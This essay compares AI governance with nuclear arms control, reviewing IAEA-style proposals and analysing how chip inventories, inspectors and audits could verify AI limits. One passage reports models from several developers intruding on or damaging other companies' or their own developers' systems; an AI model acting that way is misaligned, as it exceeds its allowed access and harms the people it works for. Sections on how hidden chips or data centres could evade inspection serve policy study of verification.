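# Nuclear Comparisons in AI Governance, and Whether Profit Is the Root of the Risk

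## Which comparisons are made, and when does one prove anything?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a nuclear analogy is an argument that infers something about AI or its governance from the history of nuclear technology. People draw the comparison because both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs and have civilian and military uses, and because many researchers think both could harm whole societies. From the same history, some people infer that AI needs an international inspectorate, while others infer that it needs a treaty between the United States and China, a state crash programme like the wartime Manhattan Project, or a balance of threats between rivals. Still others think the nuclear case is the wrong place to start, and reason from aviation, medicines, chemical weapons or the Industrial Revolution. Because these remedies conflict, readers need a way to distinguish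 comparisons that support their conclusions from those that only sound apt.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

The best-known proposal is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written by three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The founders argued that work on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field, would probably need "something like an IAEA". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its AI counterpart would have authority over every project above a threshold of capability or of compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run AI systems. It could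 inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deploys a system. Projects well below the threshold would not need a licence or face audits.

Altman and his co-authors first argue that a technology that might threaten humanity's existence calls for rules in advance, with nuclear energy as the usual historical example. They then remark, in a single sentence, that tracking compute and energy use could make the agency workable. The argument depends heavily on that remark, because an agency can only carry out inspections if there is something it can check.

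The founders also write that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. That claim is in tension with their proposal, because an agency that supervises every project above a threshold must also find undeclared projects, which is much of what enforcing a halt would involve. Perhaps states would consent to inspection but never to a halt, but the founders do not make that political argument.

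Altman has kept returning to the model in 2026, in different forms. In February he told a summit in New Delhi that the world may need a body like the IAEA to coordinate AI internationally and respond quickly as circumstances change, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). By July he was calling in the *Financial Times* for an American-led forum that would set standards, provide impartial analysis of what AI systems can do, and open the technology to countries and companies that comply. ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026), a Portuguese account of the article, quotes him as saying the forum could also guard against commercial pressures that might lead to an unsafe race. Exchanging access for compliance has a nuclear precedent, but American leadership is harder to reconcile with an agency in which rival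 powers sit together.

In October, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Altman had told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. A fuller Chinese account of that report, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* by 龙 (Long Yue), lists them. The first, which Altman prefers, is an IAEA-like body that enforces safety standards. The second would merge the main laboratories, or pool their output, in something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In the third, one company gets so far ahead that it deprives every competitor of compute; Altman called this obviously bad and said he included it for completeness. He also told staff that OpenAI must decide within a year which path to promote, and that it cannot give ground to its competitors for now.

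António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, took up the idea within weeks of OpenAI's text. In June 2023 he said he would favour an AI agency like the IAEA, which he valued for its expertise and some regulatory power, and he noted that only member states could create one. They have not done so. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue among governments, an arrangement closer to climate diplomacy than to nuclear inspection.

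Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has moved furthest from the nuclear model. In early 2025 he still recommended a research centre like CERN and a monitor like the IAEA. His July 2026 essay, "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age", instead proposes a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms pay for their own supervision under a federal regulator. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), leading AI firms would fund the new body, independent technical experts would run it, and developers would submit models for up to 30 days of review. If the risks grew serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown across the industry. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* adds that models would eventually have to pass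 the review before being deployed in the American market. A month before the essay, China had called for a global organisation open to all countries.

Hassabis hopes that the body he proposes will lead to shared international standards, so he has not given up on cooperation between states. But switching from the IAEA to FINRA as a model means changing one's mind, at least in part, about whose conduct needs watching. The IAEA exists because states might deceive one another about what they are building, while FINRA exists because firms might mistreat the people who trust them with money.

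### Nuclear governance in outline

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The following year it proposed, in the Baruch Plan, to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb in 1949. Britain, France and China had also tested bombs by 1964. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 out of "deep fears and expectations", in the words of International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. The agency's work reflects both the expectations and the fears. It has to help countries use nuclear technology for electricity and medicine, and to make sure that this help does not feed a weapons programme. It uses safeguards to check this, a system of declarations, accounting, surveillance and inspection for nuclear material.

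The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Non-proliferation means efforts to stop a weapon or dangerous capability from spreading to states or groups that lack it. Under the treaty, the five states that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member renounced the bomb and accepted IAEA safeguards, and in return gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons, though Israel has never admitted it.

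Arms control, by contrast, consists of agreements between rival states to limit the number, type, testing or use of weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first limits on their long-range forces, a treaty restricting missile defences and an interim agreement freezing the number of missile launchers. A 1987 treaty abolished a whole class of ground-launched missiles, and a 1991 treaty cut the long-range arsenals. The last agreement in this series, New START, expired in February 2026. All of these agreements depended on verification, which lets each party check that the others are complying. At first this was done with satellites and other national means of observation, but from 1987 American and Soviet officials also carried out inspections on the ground. The IAEA had no part in policing the superpowers' arsenals, which matters for proposals to create an IAEA for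 the most powerful AI developers.

### What researchers take from the nuclear case

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works from the scholarly literature on this comparison. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, ran keyword searches of two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for articles, preprints and policy reports in English, then added works from their reference lists. She included works whose main purpose was to offer insight into AI risk or governance and that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she took to include Cold War rivalry. She excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, works that make no recommendations, and works that would extend existing law to particular AI weapons.

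The first of those exclusions limits what the review can show. Someone who thinks the comparison is hopeless has little reason to write a detailed case study of it, and Hatz notes that strong criticisms of the IAEA model appeared in publications like *Foreign Affairs* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Her 43 works are therefore good evidence of how researchers use the analogy, but weaker evidence of how often it misleads people.

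She sorts the works into four problem areas. Works on the early years of a transformative technology look at episodes such as the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret. Toby Ord found that Soviet spies had defeated the security of the Manhattan Project, and concluded that rival AI teams would stay close behind a leader however tight its secrecy, leaving little time for last-minute safety work. Works on international strategy draw on deterrence and on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to defend itself make its rival feel threatened and respond in kind. Stafford and colleagues combined that dilemma with the economics of patent races in a formal model. They found that investment in safety can increase the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

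Writers on institutions and treaties constantly bring up the IAEA, usually with heavy qualifications. They note that software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI changes faster than agencies do, private companies do much of the work, and no event like Hiroshima has made governments agree about the danger. Many would rather combine functions from several existing bodies than copy one. Research on domestic safety regulation mostly draws on nuclear power stations rather than the bomb. Its advice is fairly concrete. For example, it suggests that developers should have to demonstrate in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, or that the law should channel liability for a catastrophe to the operator, as nuclear law does. Hatz describes this group as quite optimistic.

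Her central finding is that the comparison has uses besides supplying a policy to copy. It provides warnings, as well as concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing how two rivals would behave and how their situation differs from the Cold War. It also makes it possible to discuss bolder options. If Niels Bohr could put international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, a proposal for an international monopoly over compute is at least not absurd. She argues that none of these uses requires as close a similarity as copying a policy would.

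That seems right about concepts and bolder options, but Bohr's example shows only that serious people have proposed drastic measures, not that the measures work, and the post-war plans for international control failed. Warnings are more complicated, because Hatz groups two kinds of argument under that name. The first is that a nuclear success will not carry over to AI because the two differ, and, as she says, this argument relies on the difference. But she also cites the lesson that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead, since the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan that way. This second argument does depend on a similarity, though not a broad one. It holds only if China today would see an American proposal much as Moscow saw one in 1946, and for the same reason.

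### A test for analogies

Philosophers of science have long tried to say which similarities matter in an analogy. Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), distinguished two sets of relations. Horizontal relations are the similarities between the source, the case one already understands, and the target, the case one is trying to understand. When sound is compared with light, for example, an echo is like a reflection in a mirror, and pitch is like colour. Vertical relations connect the features within each case, usually as causes and effects. A long list of horizontal similarities proves little if the listed features did not help produce the outcome.

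Paul Bartha built on this in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), where he set two requirements for an argument from analogy. The arguer must say how the shared features are connected to the outcome in the source, and there must be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to break it. For historical cases, this means identifying the feature that produced the outcome in the source. The analogy supports the same outcome in the target only so far as that feature is present there and nothing blocks its effect. Even then, the analogy makes the outcome plausible but never proves it. Resemblances that had nothing to do with the outcome add no support.

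Governments have made serious mistakes by skipping this step. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials reasoned in 1965, when they decided to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. The comparison that influenced them most was with Korea, where a communist north had also attacked a non-communist south and American intervention had saved the south. In October 1964 George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, had written a long memorandum on why Vietnam was different. South Korea had a stable government and an army willing to fight, and it faced an open invasion by a massed army across a border. South Vietnam had neither such a government nor such an army, and it faced an insurgency supported by infiltrators from the North. Ball had in effect applied the test, identifying the features that produced the Korean outcome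 and finding them missing in Vietnam, but he did not persuade his colleagues. Khong's psychological explanation is that officials pick an analogy for its surface resemblance and then discount the evidence against it.

He also challenged the suspicion that politicians cite history only to sell decisions they have made for other reasons. Using declassified papers and interviews, he showed that the officials used the same analogies in private as in public, and that the Korean case helped determine which options they chose, including their care not to provoke China. In his October remarks to staff, Altman likewise favoured the same model he had been recommending in public since 2023. This is modest evidence at best of his sincerity, because the head of a company that the press watches so closely must expect a talk to employees to leak.

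The common argument that AI needs an IAEA because it is as dangerous as nuclear weapons assumes that anything dangerous enough can also be controlled, which is false. The IAEA can, most of the time, tell whether a state is diverting nuclear material. The danger of nuclear weapons explains why governments wanted such an agency, but not why inspection was possible. The bomb was just as frightening in 1946, when international control failed, as it was in 1968, when states agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments banned biological weapons in a 1972 convention, out of a fear of mass death much like the fear of nuclear war, yet that convention has no inspectorate, and negotiations to add verification collapsed in 2001.

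A claim about the thing to be inspected would repair the comparison. Nuclear weapons require material that is scarce, physical and hard to make, and inspectors can count it. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* adds that governments directly oversee far more of the supply chain for nuclear weapons than for other military technology. AI lacks that oversight. Compute may be AI's counterpart to fissile material, which is why OpenAI's founders should have given more than a sentence to tracking it. The works in Hatz's review disagree about how good a counterpart it is. Mauricio Baker thinks verification could become manageable if it concentrates on chips. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on compute, but they caution that chips emit no radiation that would reveal them, and that hardware controls cannot reach a trained model once it is released.

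Even if the comparison were soundly repaired, it would support less than OpenAI asked for. OpenAI's proposed agency would restrain whoever is furthest ahead, but the IAEA checks states that have renounced nuclear weapons and leaves the arsenals of nuclear-armed states alone.

The premise about danger also needs more care. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, compares AI's likely harms with nuclear winter rather than with the single blow of nuclear war that the usual comparison suggests. The harms would cascade through global systems in uncertain and complex ways. If that is correct, AI may never produce an unmistakable event like the one that convinced governments in 1945, and both the political demand for an agency and its feasibility become less certain.

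### AI as industrialisation

Dwarkesh Patel (2026) rejects the nuclear comparison and offers another. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* responds to a dispute between the American Department of War and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department declared it a supply chain risk, a designation that would oblige military contractors to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work. The analyst Ben Thompson had observed that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have every incentive to destroy it. So the analogy that OpenAI used to argue for an international inspectorate can also be used to argue for the supremacy of one national government.

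Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and history, answers that a nuclear bomb does one thing, while AI is a general-purpose technology that spreads across most of an economy, as electricity did. He finds it closer to industrialisation as a whole. He writes that Thompson's logic, applied to the Industrial Revolution, would have let the state requisition any factory and ruin any manufacturer who disobeyed. Industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, including aerial bombardment and poison gas, but in his account free societies regulated those particular weapons and left industry in private hands. He would treat AI the same way, by banning specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and passing laws that stop governments from using AI for surveillance.

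The same test applies to his comparison. In his source case, societies contained dangerous products without taking over production. He names two features, the breadth of industry's uses and, for AI, the number of companies able to supply it. He would agree that an entity must not be a private company if it alone could build robot armies and superhuman hackers and its lead looked insurmountable. His disagreement with Thompson therefore rests on his forecast that AI will stay competitive at every layer of the supply chain. The scenario in which he would change his position is close to the one that Altman described to his staff and called obviously bad.

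The breadth of AI's uses supports Patel's argument less. It is a good reason to think that wholesale state control of AI would be costly and oppressive, but not that bans on particular uses would be enough. Patel infers that a certain kind of control will work from how widely useful the technology is. People who argue for an IAEA make a similar mistake when they infer this from how dangerous a technology is.

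Some bans on industrial weapons did work, partly because of features he leaves out. A bomber or a gas shell is a distinct object that somebody has to build, and a person decides to use it. The same AI model can repair software or break into it, and it may break in without a person having chosen that use. Long Yue mentions recent incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta intruded on or damaged the systems of other companies or of their own developers. A law against launching cyberattacks clearly applies to a criminal who launches one, but when a model does so in the course of some other task, the law has to regulate how the developer trained and tested the model, and then it is no longer a ban on an end use.

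Patel also simplifies the history. He counts nuclear weapons among the products of industrialisation, but governments did more than regulate their use and took control of the nuclear material itself. Free societies have also commandeered industry when they were frightened enough. Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which Patel mentions as one of the threats against Anthropic, in 1950 so that President Truman could keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War. Patel's comparison holds up well against the claim that the state must subdue an AI company because it would subdue a private bomb-maker, but it is an incomplete guide to what regulation AI needs.

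His main objection to a regulator is that terms like "catastrophic risk" are so vague that a government could use them against any model it disliked, and this objection doesn't depend on the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. He still accepts that safety measures slow down the developer that adopts them and accomplish little unless its competitors follow. That is a claim about why developers take risks, and every remedy discussed so far assumes one. A treaty would help most if governments set the pace, and a supervisor of firms would help most if firms do. The rivalry explanation is that AI is deployed riskily mainly because states fear falling behind other states. The profit explanation is that the main reason is that companies and investors gain from speed while much of the harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than those whose decisions cause it.

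## Could AI be inspected as nuclear material is?

A treaty between states and a supervisor over firms would both need someone to check who is following the rules. The IAEA has done that kind of checking for more than sixty years, and its methods are specific enough that each can be compared with a possible equivalent for AI.

### How safeguards work

A state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the government then gives the IAEA lists of all the nuclear material in the country and of its nuclear facilities, with information about their design, and the agency verifies that the lists are correct and complete. Even a false declaration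 is of some use because, as Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, it commits a dishonest state to a detailed story, which is easier to disprove than a vague one.

Each facility supports its declaration with accounts. It starts from the stock at its last count, adds what has arrived, subtracts what has left, and compares the result with a new physical count. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the itemised list this count produces, which gives each material's type, quantity, exact location, and form, such as pellets, powder or gas. If the accounts and the count disagree, somebody may have taken material, although in a plant that handles powders and liquids some of it may have stuck to the pipes.

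Inspectors then check the accounts on site. They count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Because a cheat could take a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many, inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many containers to find large gaps, and precise measurements of a random sample to find small ones. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion. Before they leave, inspectors put tamper-evident seals on containers and leave cameras running in storage areas. If the seals are intact when they return and the recordings show no movement, their last count still holds.

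The agency tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the official values as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 per cent of it. These values allow for losses in manufacture. Some critics think they are far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* restates an earlier argument that the figures for weapon-usable material should be about one-eighth as large.

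Inspectors also have to detect a diversion before the state could have turned the material into a weapon. The interval between inspections therefore depends on the material, and is about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Some critics say that modern centrifuges enrich uranium too fast for these intervals.

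The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA drew up in 1997, extends the search to places a state has not declared as nuclear facilities. A state that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, its centrifuge factories, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the other buildings on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these at 24 hours' notice and can ask to go almost anywhere else in the country. They wipe surfaces with cloths to check for particles left by enrichment and other nuclear work. More than half of the states without nuclear weapons have accepted the protocol, but the treaty does not require them to.

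If the agency finds a discrepancy, it asks the state to explain, repeats its measurements, and may request a special inspection. If these steps do not resolve it, the agency's board of 35 governments can report the state to the UN Security Council. In theory, the board can do this whenever the agency cannot verify compliance, even without proof of a bomb programme, so a refusal to admit inspectors counts against the state. In practice, the agency is more cautious. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) stresses that the agency cannot punish anyone. Sanctions depend on the Council and on individual governments.

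Most nuclear safeguards work is routine. In 2014, about 850 people in the IAEA's safeguards department oversaw some 1,300 sites and made more than 2,700 inspections, but they used their extra access under the Additional Protocol only 78 times (IAEA, 2015).

### What the inspectors caught and missed

Baker found that in about fifty years, no state is known to have diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. The record is good partly because states that wanted a bomb built it outside such facilities.

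While inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities, Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in adjacent buildings. The International Atomic Energy Agency learned how close they had come only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. After invading Kuwait, the Iraqi government also planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor, but coalition bombing happened to destroy equipment it needed for the next step. The inspectors had done what governments asked of them. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty was new, negotiators assumed that intelligence services would find secret plants, that few states could master the whole fuel cycle alone, and that no country would let foreign inspectors roam freely. The Additional Protocol was the response to Iraq's secret program.

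When inspectors first checked North Korea's declaration in 1992, they successfully detected that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, but North Korea refused. The board reported the country to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no penalty. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme in 1994 but collapsed eight years later. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

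Iran built enrichment facilities in secret, which became public in 2002. Wasil credits Iranian whistleblowers, while Baker finds it more convincing that American intelligence had tipped off the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first. After the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council, sanctions led Iran to accept limits and much closer inspection in a 2015 agreement, in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018. Inspectors continued to make discoveries, including particles of processed uranium at three undeclared sites, which Iran struggled to explain. But Iran was also able to enrich uranium almost to weapons grade in full view of the agency, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States went outside the safeguards system and bombed its enrichment plants.

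Tips from national intelligence agencies led the IAEA to undeclared sites in North Korea and Iran, and later in Syria. The agency has never had a comparable method of its own for finding such sites. The Additional Protocol gives it better ways to follow up a tip, but few states have tested the protocol by cheating, and it works slowly. At the end of 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with a protocol in force were free of undeclared activity.

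### Chips in place of uranium

Baker sketches how a treaty could apply the same procedure to AI chips, to illustrate what is possible rather than to recommend it. He did the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, and it appeared a month before the founders' proposal. States would declare every cutting-edge AI chip, with its serial number and location, and the machines that make such chips. They would keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, stores and recycling plants, or in transit between them. Inspectors would ask to see chips chosen at random by serial number. Cameras would monitor server rooms as they do plutonium stores, and any tampering with a chip would have to leave signs. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear material, or less.

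Random checks suit this task well. Suppose a state declares a million chips but has secretly moved 29,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who asks to see about 100 chips at random has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip, if the state cannot forge serial numbers or move chips between sites before the visit.

Undeclared chips are AI's version of the Iraqi problem. The most advanced chips should be easier to track than uranium because they come from far fewer places. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Inspectors could put instruments on the machines to record output, check the factories' purchases of materials, and search shipments at the gates, as American and Soviet monitors once did outside each other's missile plants. To find hidden data centres, they would rely on satellite images, records of equipment purchases,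 and the right to visit suspicious sites at short notice.

In other respects AI is harder to inspect. Enrichment leaves traces that inspectors can pick up with a cloth long afterwards, but a finished training run leaves no such residue. Inspectors can also measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, and so how close the material is to being usable in a weapon, whereas a chip that has spent a month training a dangerous model looks the same as one that has been forecasting the weather. Baker accepts that nuclear inspection offers no precedent for checking what software a machine has run. His optimism depends on someone inventing ways to do this without exposing the owner's secrets.

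Two years later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examined those methods in detail in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They separate checking declared uses of chips from ruling out undeclared ones, much as the original safeguards differ from the Additional Protocol. They describe six layers of verification, three of them technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record things like power use. An inspector could rerun parts of a declared training run on trusted computers to see whether the results match, then use the power readings to check that the declared work accounts for everything the data centre did. The other layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The researchers found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get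 round the hardware layers until much more research is done. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but how well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### How many chips make a significant quantity?

Suppose a rule covers every training run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier developers. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of that size would therefore need 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴), or 2.5 × 10¹¹, seconds of one chip's time, which is about 2.9 million chip-days. A single chip would take nearly 8,000 years, while about 29,000 chips would finish in 100 days.

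That gives inspectors a figure to work with, as 8 kilograms does for plutonium. But developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. The table shows the effect of each threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency if the chips stay the same. The last column assumes that a chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and the rest of the server.

| Efficiency of algorithms | Operations for the same result | Chip-days | Chips for a 100-day run | Power |
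|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 3 times better | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 960,000 | 9,600 | 14 megawatts |
| 9 times better | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 320,000 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 27 times better | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 107,000 | 1,100 | 1.5 megawatts |

After one tripling, a developer can train a model as capable as those the rule was meant to catch while staying at a third of the threshold. Baker therefore notes that governments would have to keep updating the threshold. But lowering it makes the inspectors' work harder, because they have to find 9,600 missing chips instead of 29,000, in a building that uses a third of the electricity. In the example of a million declared chips, 100 random checks were enough to expose the original diversion. After two triplings, an inspector would need about 930 checks. Baker and colleagues set out to cover projects that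 run thousands of chips for months, and after three triplings the hidden project needs only about 1,100 chips, at the very bottom of that range.

Timely detection also becomes harder. A developer that keeps its 29,000 chips can finish the run in 33 days after one tripling and in 11 days after two. An inspector who came every three months could miss the entire run, so the agency would need continuous records rather than visits.

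Plutonium is much less troublesome. Better bomb designs use less of it, which is partly why critics object to the 8-kilogram figure, but physics sets a minimum. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI, at least not one near today's practice.

A fixed threshold is tolerable for supervising the frontier, as OpenAI's founders proposed, but poor for non-proliferation. The leading developers use their efficiency gains to train better models rather than cheaper ones, so the threshold would continue to cover them, but companies a year or two behind would fall below it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of training and also prohibit dangerous kinds of AI research, including research that would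 make the limits impossible to verify. The proposal is consistent, but it requires policing what people study, and counting chips is of little help with that.

### Three objections to the comparison

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn think the whole exercise is misguided. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that AI is too general, that it has no ingredient a government can withhold, and that its strategic value is a matter of degree.

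They agree with Dwarkesh Patel that AI has broader uses than nuclear technology, and add that nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy. This breadth is a good argument against licensing all AI. It is a weaker argument against a rule that starts at 29,000 chips, because very few organisations train anything on that scale and everyone else could carry on as before.

Generality causes more trouble at the next step, where an inspector has to tell a permitted run from a forbidden one. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, disputes the common claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and military use. She writes that most proliferation crises centred on disagreement about where the line was. States negotiated it, and they adopted the instruments they could agree on rather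 than the most foolproof ones. The centrifuges support her account, because the same machines can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, and what Iran could do with its own was in dispute for twenty years. But the negotiators could measure the quantities they were arguing over, such as kilograms and percentages of uranium-235. The equivalent for AI would be a measure of how dangerous a model is, and a count of operations is a poor substitute.

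Horowitz and Kahn rely most on the objection that AI has no excludable input, one that a supplier can keep from others. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but smugglers move them, Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.

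Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, nearly five times as many as the training run above requires. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

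This shows that chips get smuggled when a government bans their sale and has little means of tracking them. It is weaker evidence about a treaty under which China had agreed to declare its chips and admit inspectors. The IAEA does not try to keep uranium from its members, and a country with its own mines and enrichment plants can still be under safeguards. Similarly, a Chinese chip industry would weaken American export controls much more than it would weaken an inspection agreement, although inspectors would then need access to Chinese factories too. Smuggling does make it harder to establish an opening balance, the initial count of chips. An inspector arriving in China now might face hundreds of thousands of chips with no reliable sales record, and would have to start from whatever the government chose to declare. The IAEA was in that position in North Korea in 1992, but it could tell from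 the plutonium that the declaration was false.

The objection succeeds for trained models. A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the file can copy it. At one byte per number, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Eight kilograms of plutonium would take up less than half a litre, but plutonium gives off radiation, and a state that hands it over no longer has it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep them private, but rivals can still learn from the model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Controls on chips can restrict both training a model and running it for millions of users,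 because both take many chips. They don't prevent someone from running a copy on a few machines, which may be all a criminal needs.

Horowitz and Kahn say that even the oldest atomic bomb transforms a country's strategic position, while the value of AI depends on how well it performs. That seems true of present systems, but it makes verification easier in one respect. If minor cheating brings only a small advantage, inspectors can be slow and miss small violations and still do their job. American and Russian arms control worked this way. Russia had spent about five years developing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty before the United States accused it, but the accusation still came in time to matter, since after another five years Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, by American accounts.

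An AI lead might not stay small, though, if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that superintelligence could give its builder a lasting advantage, but they argue that the concept is ambiguous and unproven. OpenAI's founders proposed their agency for superintelligence. The objection is therefore strong against treating today's AI like nuclear weapons, but it applies to the founders' proposal only if superintelligence is unlikely or a long way off.

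### Auditors inside the companies

Krawec avoids the general debate by asking what 24 of the IAEA's tools for evaluating states would look like for AI. For each she considers technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political will, and how soon it could start. She discusses three at length. A shared database of public information about models and chips scores high because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. IAEA analysts already maintain a similar database using news, scientific papers and trade reports. Voluntary reporting by developers scores in the middle because they already publish some of what they would report. An inventory of the hardware in every data centre scores low because no organisation has the power to demand one.

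The inventory is the most important tool in nuclear safeguards. Companies know what hardware they own, so technology does not explain the inventory's low score for AI. The database would be worth having, but the IAEA uses public information to corroborate what states declare and inspectors measure, and AI has no such declarations or measurements yet.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) assumes that governments will find the political will, and argues that the United States and China could verify limits on AI now, without waiting for tamper-proof chips. Choussat and Khoja, of the American research organisation the Center for AI Safety, propose that each country place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around freely, question employees, and read messages, code and records of computing jobs, but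 could not change anything. Most companies, they say, already log their experiments and record what appears on their employees' screens, so giving inspectors access would largely mean sharing existing records.

This would fill the largest gap in chip counting. An auditor who reads the logs can see what a run is for and test the resulting model, so it matters less that a threshold set in number of operations becomes outdated. Inspectors could also enforce rules that they couldn't check by counting hardware, such as a ban on AI systems conducting AI research on their own, or a limit on post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a more capable product.

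The AI inspections that Choussat and Khoja propose would expose more secrets than nuclear inspections did. Nuclear inspections were acceptable partly because inspectors learned so little. Under New START, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that visitors could count them without seeing their design. Choussat and Khoja defend the greater exposure by saying that states can steal most of the AI companies' secrets anyway. The laboratories probably are easy to penetrate, but a thief gets fragments, late and at some risk, while an accredited inspector would get nearly everything at once. If states can already steal most of the secrets, the country with the better spies also has less to gain from mutual inspection, and may want something else in return.

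Auditors can work only in laboratories that somebody has declared. To rule out hidden ones, Choussat and Khoja would have the main chip suppliers hand over their production and sales records, which inspectors would compare with the declared data centres, satellite images and electricity use. Production records would give a good estimate of how many chips exist, but would not show where the smuggled ones are. The proposal therefore needs a chip census almost as much as Baker's does, even if it needs no new technology inside the companies.

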